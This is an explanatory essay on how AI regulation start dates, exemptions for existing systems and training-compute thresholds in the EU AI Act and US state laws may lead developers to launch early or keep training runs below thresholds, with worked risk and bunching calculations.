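Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress often makes a permanent catastrophe less likely. Their simplest case contains only state hazard, the risk from remaining at a given level of technology. If the world must spend 40 months at a level with a hazard of 0.5 per cent a month before it reaches safety, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, this takes 20 months and the risk falls to about 9.5 per cent. If the world stops at the dangerous level forever, a catastrophe is certain eventually.

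The argument holds only if a safe level exists. If every later level is also dangerous and the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that there is hope because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. In their illustration, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-run survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 per cent, so the benefit may be small.

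Danger may instead come from developing something new. The paper models this *transition risk* as growing with the speed of progress raised to some power. Doubling the speed halves the time needed for the same progress, so the effect on total risk depends on how much the monthly hazard rises.

| Exponent | Monthly hazard at double speed | Total risk over the same progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state hazard only) | Unchanged | Halves |
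| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times | Doubles |

(The last column refers to cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small.)

According to the abstract of the revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be quite high. But faster growth increases transition risk if hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

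A regulatory deadline could create that problem by crowding experiments together. In the earlier example, 25 models come out in December instead of five a month from December to April. With an exponent of 1, the crowding does not change total risk. With an exponent of 1.2, it raises the total by 38 per cent, and with an exponent of 2, it multiplies the total by five.

The right exponent depends partly on whether one safety effort can cover many experiments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast wastewater monitoring, which can detect an outbreak from any of several laboratories, with protective equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself. Similarly, a new method for finding hidden faults in models might protect every developer, while a team of outside testers can examine only a limited number of models in the time available. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when safety efforts are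 easy to share and a government responds sensibly to danger, faster progress can lower total risk even with an exponent above 1. They also warn that their model overstates how easily safety efforts are shared.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly study progress in which all the technologies that affect risk advance together. A rush before a deadline is different, because moving a model launch from March to the previous December doesn't bring forward vaccines, better defences against hackers or the regulator's hiring. The paper includes a case of this kind, where safety measures improve on a fixed calendar and only the dangerous technology speeds up. If safety measures reduce danger in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, and the technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance of long-run survival is about 14 per cent. If the technology instead grows in direct proportion to 1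 + t while safety measures improve at the same rate as before, that chance falls to zero.

The optimistic result would apply better to a rush if early launches also made society respond earlier, for example by prompting parliament to move the application date forward. A government that sticks to its published date rules out that response.

### Weaker than an oil rush, or worse

AI developers might rush less than oil owners because they have no *scarcity rent* to protect. Scarcity rent is what an owner earns above the cost of extraction because oil is limited, and a future tax could take much of it. A developer that only wants to avoid a testing rule may have far less to lose.

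The conclusion holds if a rule gives existing models no relief and early work brings no lasting advantage. The developer is then like the firms that sold 60 units before the tax whether or not they expected it. But an exemption can produce a bigger rush than scarcity does, as the storable product showed. The most convincing example of a rush in ordinary markets involved trucks, which manufacturers can build in any number.

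Front-loading can occur even without scarcity or an exemption. In a model by Smulders and colleagues, an announced coal tax leads households to save more, which raises energy use. This mechanism probably matters little for AI, since a testing rule for a few developers would hardly change national saving.

Developers also earn a rent, but it comes from being ahead of rivals rather than from owning a scarce resource. This rent disappears as rivals catch up, with or without a rule, so a developer already has reason to launch promptly. The rule adds to that pressure only to the extent that the developer would lose more of its lead by launching after the rule's date than before it.

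Later reductions offset a rush in AI as well as one in oil. The claim that a rush in AI does more harm because it lacks this offset is wrong for the number of launches and exaggerated for step hazards. A model released in December isn't released again in March. Taking a step four months early replaces a later step that would have been somewhat safer. With Gan's learning rate, the avoided danger is about 71 per cent of the added danger. This is close to the oil example with a fixed stock, where the avoided later damage was worth 80 per cent of the extra early damage. If safety research achieved nothing, the step hazards would cancel completely.

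State hazard fits the conclusion much better, because nothing offsets a model's extra months in use unless its developer also retires it early, and a successor released early adds extra months of its own. Reaching Trammell and Aschenbrenner's safe level sooner would offset the extra months by ending the dangerous period earlier, but only if the early launch brought that level forward. The oil example has no close parallel to the lasting loss of a safeguard under a permanent exemption.

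### Where the comparison with resources still works

The timing of a rule matters in AI for much the same reason as in oil. Developers who know that stricter requirements are coming have a reason to compare launching before they take effect with launching after. Whether this changes their timing depends on what they can carry over from before that date.

Long-lived investments can also slow activity before a rule takes effect, as they did for coal plants. If a data centre would need five years to earn back its cost, and the company planning it expects a ban on the largest training runs in three years, the company may build a smaller one or none at all. That would leave less compute for a rush to train before the ban. This effect should be weaker than it was for coal plants, since a data centre's owner can switch it from training to serving customers.

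A law could create a fixed stock by giving each developer a total allowance of training compute for ten years, so that any operation used this year would be unavailable later. Developers would then face the oil owner's choice between using the stock now and saving it. An announcement that tests would become stricter in year six would lead some of them to use their allowance sooner. But better algorithms would let them do more with each operation later, which would encourage waiting, as a rising oil price does. A developer would save its allowance as long as the expected gain from better algorithms outweighed the burden of the stricter tests and the disadvantage of falling behind its rivals.

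## Start dates and exemptions for existing systems in AI law

An exemption for existing systems is often the main benefit of launching before a regulatory date, and the EU's AI Act contains several. Existing general-purpose models get two extra years to comply. Existing generative systems got four extra months to start marking their output. Most existing high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, never have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The Act therefore gives companies that sell hiring tools or medical software a strong reason to launch early, and developers of the largest models a much weaker one.

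### Dates in the AI Act

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The table shows the dates as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules.

| Rule | Start for new systems | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| First list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | No exemption |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
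| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Had to comply by 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images made without consent and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | No exemption |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |

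(High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.)

The high-risk rules were originally due on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators agreed on the new dates in May 2026. Parliament approved them on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the old dates, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026). Stopping compliance work in November was therefore much riskier for a vendor than stopping after the May agreement.

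The Commission proposed giving existing systems until 2 February 2027 to start marking AI output, but the final text brought this deadline forward to 2 December 2026. The extra months apply only to systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, so an image generator launched on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day. Mayer Brown (2026) describes December as the date from which the marking duty applies, but this is true only for the existing systems.

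Launching two days earlier would have given that developer four extra months. This probably mattered little to most firms, since more than 180 organisations had already signed a code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content when the duty began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026).

### What counts as an old model

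Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

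The value of the two extra years for existing models depends on how much a developer can change a model without creating a new one. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, as the start of a model. Anything the same developer later builds on that run counts as the same model.

Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* concludes that a developer can argue that an updated model keeps its extra time to comply. A new large pre-training run would end that extra time. Under earlier working documents, a model also counted as new if its developer modified it using more than a third of the original training compute. The final guidelines apply that test only when another company modifies the model.

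Suppose a developer released a model in July 2025 and improved it during 2026, using half as much compute as the original training. On this reading, the developer can wait until August 2027 to comply. Another company that made the same improvement to a copy of the model would become the provider of the modified version and have to comply immediately. The reading is non-binding, so a developer that relies on it takes some legal risk.

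Under this definition, a developer benefits from getting any version of a model onto the market before the date, even a rough one. Offering it through a programming interface or chatbot is enough, even for free. A developer that finished pre-training in June 2025 could have sold access to an unpolished version in July and kept the extra time for the finished model released that winter. In the earlier calculation, this would make *c*, the cost of hurry, much smaller, because the developer wouldn't have to rush the final product. There is no public evidence that any developer did this deliberately.

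It is less clear whether a trial counts as a release. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) says developers commonly try out unreleased models on public comparison sites such as LMArena, with some users of an existing product, or in private previews for selected customers. CERRE is a think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes this paper. The Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing "in real-world conditions", and CERRE says the boundary needs clarifying. A developer would gain if a preview just before a cutoff counted as a release. It would also gain if a preview after the cutoff didn't count, because it could then run one before meeting the duties.

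Developers also had less to gain from launching before the August 2025 cutoff than the two-year difference suggests, because a developer worried only about fines gained just one year. In the earlier example of a model that stays on sale for four years, the exemption would then remove a quarter of compliance costs instead of half, and the longest worthwhile change to the launch date would fall from 4 months to 2.8.

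The Commission also promised some flexibility. A developer with a model in training on 2 August 2025 could tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, how and when it would comply. The Commission said it would give particular consideration to firms releasing their first model with systemic risk. Even after 2027, developers of models released before the cutoff need not retrain them to correct what they did in the past if this is impossible, or recover details of the training data if this would be disproportionately hard. They must explain such gaps publicly.

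### Article 111 and high-risk systems

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and make the software accurate and robust under the high-risk rules. Article 111 of the Act determines whether the company is exempt from these requirements because its software is already in use.

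To qualify, the company must have placed the software on the EU market or put it into service before 2 December 2027; finishing development by then is not enough. Placing it on the market means first supplying it there as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Putting it into service includes a company's first use of its own system, so a retailer that builds a ranking tool for itself and starts using it in November 2027 also qualifies.

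The postponement moved this cutoff as well as the start of the duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 177*, an online copy of part of the Act's preamble, the original exemption covered systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. Under that rule, a hiring tool launched in March 2027 would have had to comply from its first day, but it is now exempt.

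For regulated products, the start date for the duties moved by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028, but the cutoff for the exemption moved by two, from August 2026 to August 2028. If AI software for a medical scanner launched in March 2027, it would originally have had to comply that August. Now it may never have to, as long as its design stays the same.

One lawful sale covers later identical units, so a manufacturer that sells one scanner in July 2028 could still sell identical scanners under the old terms in 2035. This rule is in the amendment's preamble, not in Article 111 itself, though courts use preambles to interpret EU laws.

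### Which changes end the exemption

The exemption ends when the design changes significantly. The Commission's copy of the preamble equates such a change with a "substantial modification". The Act uses that term for high-risk systems that have already passed a *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.

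This definition fits exempt systems badly because they never had to pass the assessment. CERRE notes a similar problem with general-purpose AI systems, which also lack an assessed version to compare changes against. An authority might treat every change to an exempt system as unplanned, so that any change affecting compliance ends the exemption. Or it might compare the system with its design on the cutoff date and look for important differences. The amendment's preamble supports a fairly strict approach, since it protects further sales only while the design "remains unchanged".

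The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. CERRE describes a retailer that uses a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using the tool to judge current employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds video analysis, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. It would then become the provider of the modified system and take on a provider's duties.

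CERRE finds other changes harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its job openings, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. The vendor might replace the tool's general-purpose model with a newer one that makes noticeably different predictions.

How long many exemptions last could depend on whether replacing a system's underlying model counts as a significant change. If it does, a hiring tool built on another company's model could lose its exemption within a few years, when that company withdraws the old version. If it doesn't, the tool's vendor could keep installing better models through the 2030s without ever complying. CERRE recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and don't count as significant.

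Until then, a vendor has some reason to leave an exempt product unchanged, much as owners of old coal boilers had reason to keep repairing them. It might hesitate to improve its safeguards, since CERRE lists new filters and safety thresholds among the changes that can affect a system's risk. Ordinary security fixes should be less likely to end the exemption, because general EU product guidance treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

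The rules are stricter for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must both comply by 2 August 2030. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, gives the date as 31 December 2030, but the deadline in the adopted text is 2 August. The 31 December deadline applies to AI in certain large IT systems established by EU law.

### The dispute over the delay

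Soares interviewed three critics in April 2026, while legislators were still negotiating. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption a loophole. He warned that it encourages companies to launch systems before the rules begin, especially the riskiest ones, because those face the most obligations.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that hiring software launched before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely if nobody altered it substantially. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected that a large share of the high-risk systems launched by then would never have to comply. He thought some companies might rush out risky products to avoid the cost of complying.

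All three were predicting what companies would do, and the article names no company that had changed a launch date. But the final law kept both the delay and the exemption, so the incentive they described now exists.

The earlier calculation shows how strong the incentive to launch early might be. Suppose compliance would cost a hiring-software vendor €400,000, the top of the range that *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites for some systems. The vendor thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rules will start on time and never expects to change the design, so the exemption would save it the whole cost. If launching one month early costs €10,000 and the cost grows as before, the vendor would bring the launch forward by up to 5.7 months. If compliance cost only €100,000, the limit would be 2.8 months.

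This supports Lagodinsky's point that heavier obligations create a stronger incentive, though the limit rises more slowly than the cost. However, high-risk systems largely face the same requirements and differ in how much work they need to meet them. A vendor that already tests for bias and keeps good records would save little by launching early compared with one that does neither. The exemption is therefore most attractive to companies whose products would benefit most from the rules.

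Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not yet know how to comply. The amendment's preamble attributes this to late technical standards and to national governments that were slow to set up the authorities responsible for the rules. More than 110 European businesses had asked for a two-year pause, largely for this reason, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a parliamentary committee in January 2026 that the extra time would allow work on guidelines and standards.

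This is a good reason to start the duties later, but a weaker one to exempt everything launched in the meantime, because the standards should be available when the duties begin. Legislators could have required those systems to comply after a grace period, as they did for marking AI output. The original reasons for the exemption were legal certainty, time to adapt and avoiding disruption to systems already in use. These reasons apply better to a tool a hospital bought in 2023 than to one a vendor launches in November 2027 with full knowledge of the rules.

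Another reply is that software rarely stays the same for long. A vendor that keeps its product competitive will probably change it enough to lose the exemption, so Vranken's prediction seems too pessimistic for products that change quickly, such as hiring software built on language models. The prediction is more convincing for AI built into machines that hospitals keep for ten years or more.

Customers may also insist on compliance. If a city government buys a high-risk system in 2027, the system must meet the rules by August 2030, so the city has good reason to ask how the vendor will make it comply. A vendor that builds a compliant version for public buyers might sell the same version to everyone. But private buyers have no such deadline, and some may prefer a cheaper version that doesn't comply.

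Exempt systems are still subject to other laws and to the AI Act's bans, which apply to old systems as well as new ones. An employer that uses biased software, for example, can still break discrimination or data protection law. But Lagodinsky argues that existing product laws lack safeguards written for AI. Caroli gave the example of a chatbot in a doll that tells a child to do something harmful. If AI in toys came under toy-safety law instead of the AI Act, she said, nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until legislators updated that law.

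No one can yet check who is right about high-risk systems, because the first cutoff is still a year away. The documented rush to buy trucks began only seven months before the engine standard. A rush in hiring software with similar timing would start around May 2027, and outsiders might not see it, because exempt systems don't have to appear in the EU's public database of high-risk AI.

### Model releases around 2 August

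For general-purpose models, the cutoff has passed. These are some of the better-known releases in the weeks around 2 August 2025.

| Release | Developer | Date in 2025 | Days from 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 24 before |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 11 July | 22 before |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 28 July | 5 before |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google | 1 August | 1 before |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 5 August | 3 after |
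| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August | 3 after |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August | 5 after |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 21 August | 19 after |

Four releases came before the cutoff and four after. The three released in the week after it are the most informative, because their developers could have gained two extra years by launching a few days sooner. In the earlier example, where launching a month early costs $1 million, moving GPT-5 from 7 August to 1 August would cost about $40,000. OpenAI would have had reason to move the launch if it had valued the exemption at even a small fraction of the $16 million in that example.

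OpenAI may have seen almost no value in it, because fines were a year away and both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so they were already preparing to comply. Launching six days earlier may also have been harder than the formula assumes, if the last safety tests or the computing capacity for launch were not ready.

The releases may have qualified for the extra time anyway. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and if Opus 4.1 came from the same pre-training run, it counted as the same model under the Commission's guidelines. The same applies to GPT-5 if OpenAI built it on a model already on the EU market. Outsiders can't tell from a new name whether there was a new pre-training run.

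The release of gpt-oss is harder to explain this way, because it was OpenAI's first language model with public weights since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI published the weights, an irreversible step, three days after the cutoff. This is modest evidence that the date did not drive the timing of releases by the largest American developers.

It is harder to tell whether the earlier releases were timed to the cutoff. Google launched Deep Think the day before, but it had announced the feature in May, and Deep Think was a mode of the existing Gemini 2.5 family. The Chinese developers of GLM and Kimi release models often and compete with each other. A list of famous models also leaves out hundreds of smaller ones, whose developers may have had fewer lawyers and more to gain from a two-year delay.

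The European Commission may hold better evidence. It expected developers to notify it by mid-August 2025 of any model with systemic risk that they had trained, were training or planned to train for later release in the EU. Those notices could show which models were nearly finished at the cutoff, and comparing them with launch dates could show whether developers had hurried to release models that were almost ready. But the Commission protects business secrets, so outside researchers may never see the details.

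The date 2 August 2026 is a weaker test, because it brought enforcement but no new exemption for models. A model released in July 2026 was subject to the same duties as one released in August. A developer could still gain by launching in July, because it could postpone a risk assessment that the Act required before release and be compliant by the time fines became possible. The guidelines say that the Commission will use fines against providers that are not fully compliant on 2 August, which suggests that it might overlook earlier lapses that a developer had already fixed.

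The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the AI Office spent the year before enforcement helping developers and holding what the Office calls technical compliance dialogues. The firm finds it hard to predict how the Office will use its new powers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If these inquiries lead to large fines, developers may take the next deadline, in August 2027, more seriously. But that deadline gives them no reason to launch early, because it ends an exemption that new models can no longer get. They may withdraw some older models that aren't worth the cost of compliance.

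### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's law on frontier models is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. How these laws affect existing models depends on the specific duty, and neither law gives those models a fixed grace period.

Both states tie the transparency report to deployment, so a model deployed before the law takes effect needs no report until its developer changes it substantially. The EU's exemption for high-risk systems works similarly, and in both cases it is unclear what counts as a substantial change. But large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the company and cover its existing frontier models, so launching a model early doesn't avoid them.

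| | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models already released | Two extra years | No transparency report until substantially modified | No transparency report until substantially modified |
| Company-wide safety framework | Old models have until August 2027 | Covers old models from the start | Covers old models from the start |

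New York's start date gives most developers little reason to rush a release. A company that launches a model in December 2026 avoids New York's report for that model, but it must still publish a very similar one in California, where the duty has applied for almost a year. An exemption from a second law saves little in compliance costs when that law closely copies one that already applies.

California's date was a better opportunity, because it was the first of its kind in the United States. Several major models came out shortly before it, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The timing is weak evidence of front-loading. All three developers already published safety documents with their major models, so launching before January saved them little paperwork. They were also competing closely, and Google's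 launch alone gave the other two a reason to respond quickly.

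## Compute thresholds and the runs planned near them

New York's law will start to bind every developer on 1 January 2027, whereas a developer reaches a training-compute threshold only when its own models grow large enough. A developer close to the threshold can put off the extra duties by training a smaller model than it would like. Economists can detect this kind of avoidance in tax records. The public figures on AI models show no sign of it so far, but they are too few and too rough to rule it out.

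### The thresholds in force

| Where | Threshold | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^23 FLOP | The model normally counts as general-purpose, with duties on documentation, copyright and training data |
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission, risk assessments, incident reports, stronger security |
| California | 10^26 operations | A short transparency report for each new model, and reports of serious incidents |
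| California | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| New York | The same two tests | Much the same as California |
| Illinois | The same two tests | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |

The lowest threshold, from the European Commission's guidelines, is a rough guide and covers only models that can generate language, or images or video from text. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained only to play chess falls outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP. The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP but raised the threshold to 10^23 because its examples of models below that level came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers.

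The AI Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold, and a developer can contest the presumption it creates. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the developer. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

The Commission can also place a smaller model in the stricter class. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this with ESM3, a protein model trained with only 10^24 FLOP. A developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP is therefore less likely to face the extra duties, but still could.

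A developer falls under California's law as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's heavier duties depend on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a developer that first earns more than $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027. New York originally defined large developers by compute but switched to California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois followed in July 2026 and is the first state to require yearly outside audits (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would also use the 10^26 threshold (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

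### A separate date for each developer

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that training compute for frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year. Suppose a developer's largest run uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP and that figure quadruples each year, doubling every six months. The developer would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 14 months and 10^26 about 20 months later. It can plan for those dates much as it would plan for the date a rule starts to apply.

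Unlike the date a rule starts to apply, the day a developer crosses a compute threshold can be postponed by limiting the size of its training runs. This is the reverse of front-loading, because the developer does hazardous work later or on a smaller scale, but without the safeguards that crossing the threshold would trigger.

A developer has more reason to wait if it expects the threshold to rise. The Commission must adjust the EU's threshold when technological change requires it, and California's first yearly review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027. A developer that stays just under 10^26 for a year might never have to cross that threshold while it still applies.

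### How economists detect bunching

Emmanuel Saez (2010) looked for bunching among American taxpayers at incomes where the tax rate on the next dollar goes up. Earning more still leaves those taxpayers better off, so the theory predicts pile-ups at those incomes but no gaps above them. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem (2013) studied Pakistan, where crossing certain income thresholds raised the tax rate on everything a person earned. Someone just above a threshold could take home less than someone just below it, so there should be a pile-up below the threshold and a gap above it.

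A compute threshold resembles the Pakistani tax system, because a single extra operation brings the whole set of duties. To test for bunching, an economist counts the cases in narrow size ranges, fits a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, and extends the curve across the middle to estimate what the counts would have been without the threshold. The economist then compares the excess just below the threshold with the shortfall just above it. If people moved from one side to the other, the two should roughly match, and the width of the gap above the threshold shows how far people were willing to move. Some people always remain in the gap, perhaps because they can't adjust or don't know the rule. Kleven and Waseem used the number who remained to estimate how many taxpayers failed to respond.

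The same reasoning works for training runs. Suppose that crossing the threshold C* costs a developer $8 million, and that the best size for its next run, ignoring the duties, is C. If it shrinks the run to C*, it loses

$50 million × (ln(C/C*))²

The loss depends on the proportion by which the run shrinks, because the formula uses the natural logarithm, ln. A small reduction costs almost nothing, as does hurrying a launch slightly. Shrinking the run pays if the loss is below $8 million. This requires ln(C/C*) to be below 0.4, so C must be below about 1.5 times the threshold.

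With the threshold at 10^25, a developer that wanted to use 12 × 10^24 FLOP loses about $1.7 million by stopping at the threshold, so it stops there. One that wanted 20 × 10^24 would lose $24 million, so it crosses and pays the $8 million. If developers would otherwise plan ten runs in each of four equal ranges (equal in proportion, that is), the duties change the counts like this:

| Size of run, relative to the threshold | Runs without the duties | Runs with the duties |
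|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.67 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 to 1.49 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.49 to 2.23 | 10 | 10 |

An economist who knew the $50 million figure could also infer the cost of crossing the threshold from where the gap ended. A gap ending at 1.49 times the threshold would imply a cost of $8 million, and one ending at 1.2 times would imply $1.7 million.

If the best size doubles every six months, it takes about 3.5 months to grow from the threshold to 1.49 times the threshold, so the duties delay the developer's crossing by that long. Slower growth lengthens the delay. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. If a developer's runs grew at that pace, the delay would be about five months.

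Whether this makes anyone less safe depends on how quickly danger rises with compute. At the far end of the range, the developer trains with a third less compute and avoids the safeguards. The safeguard in the earlier hazard example halved a model's danger, so to make up for losing it, the smaller model would have to be half as dangerous as the larger one without safeguards. That would require danger to more than triple each time compute doubles. A developer that cuts its compute by only a tenth avoids the same safeguards but reduces the danger even less.

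### Who would shrink a run to save $8 million

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An extra $8 million is a serious expense for a $30 million run. But it is less than a thousandth of the cost of the roughly $10 billion clusters that the largest developers were already building when Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) appeared.

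The largest developers would also lose more by shrinking a run, because they could lose many customers if their model were slightly weaker. If the $50 million in the formula becomes $1 billion, shrinking is worthwhile only for runs up to 1.09 times the threshold, and the delay falls to a little over three weeks.

The revenue test in the American laws further reduces the incentive to stay under 10^26. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue faces only light duties when it crosses that threshold. For a developer with more revenue, an $8 million cost is at most 1.6 per cent of a year's revenue.

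The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold has no revenue test, so even a fairly small company that crosses it faces the full set of duties. A company that publishes its model under a free licence also loses an exemption from some of the documentation duties. Developers are therefore more likely to keep training runs just below the EU's threshold than the American one, and those approaching it for the first time are the most likely to do so. Once a developer has hired security staff and written its risk procedures, a second large model should add much less to its costs.

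### Models near the EU threshold

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It listed another 22 that were probably below that threshold but that it could not confidently rule out.

Six of the estimates lie between 1.0 and 1.2 times the threshold: two models from Inflection and one each from Aramco, Mistral, Huawei and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. In the worked example, the range from 1 to 1.49 times the threshold would be empty. Epoch's list has no visible gap there, with six models in that range and six in the range from 1.49 to 2.23.

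This list provides little evidence of how developers respond to the duties, because nearly all these models came out before the duties began in August 2025. Inflection announced the first of its two models in November 2023, before negotiators had agreed on the Act. The list is more useful as a baseline for later models. If none of them fall in the same compute range as these six, the threshold becomes a plausible explanation.

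Meta trained its video model Movie Gen with slightly less than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but probably not in order to stay below it, because Meta had already trained its language model Llama 3.1-405B with almost four times that amount.

Epoch's figures are also too imprecise to reveal a gap of the size in the example. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers a language model's compute from its test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, wider than the whole range in which developers in the example shrink their runs. The method gave an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, placing the model on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch also calculated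 8.4 × 10^24 for Inflection-2.5 but recorded 10^25, because it assumed Inflection had used at least as much compute as for its previous model.

Even developers' own figures for training compute can be imprecise. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025) explains that the EU's guidelines allow any estimation method that is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 10.4 × 10^24.

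Even with perfect figures, there would be few models to count. Suppose six models would normally fall just above the threshold, and developers shrink half of them to avoid it. Three would remain, but chance alone would leave three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. The 33 models on Epoch's list also came from only twelve developers, so they include at most twelve cases of a developer crossing the threshold for the first time.

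Researchers can't compare the sizes of training runs before and after the 10^26 threshold became known, because runs of that size didn't exist before. The figure first became prominent in a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The first known model above it, xAI's Grok-3, came out a month later.

The AI Office is better placed than outside researchers to detect a pile-up of models below the 10^25 threshold. Developers notify it only of models above the threshold, but most developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation that covers the computing resources they used, and provide it on request. The Office could therefore ask for the figures on both sides of the threshold. Models under free licences might be missing, since their developers may be exempt from this duty.

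### How many models will cross

The two main forecasts date from spring 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects the total compute available for AI and divides it among models of different sizes. Epoch AI starts from spending on the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year.

| Forecast | Threshold | By | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
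| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

(Epoch's ranges come from a cautious and an aggressive scenario. The other two are 90 per cent confidence intervals.)

In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, so both forecasts imply rapid growth. Neither accounts for developers that deliberately stay below a threshold, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* warns that the rules could make large models less attractive to release, in which case its forecast would be too high.

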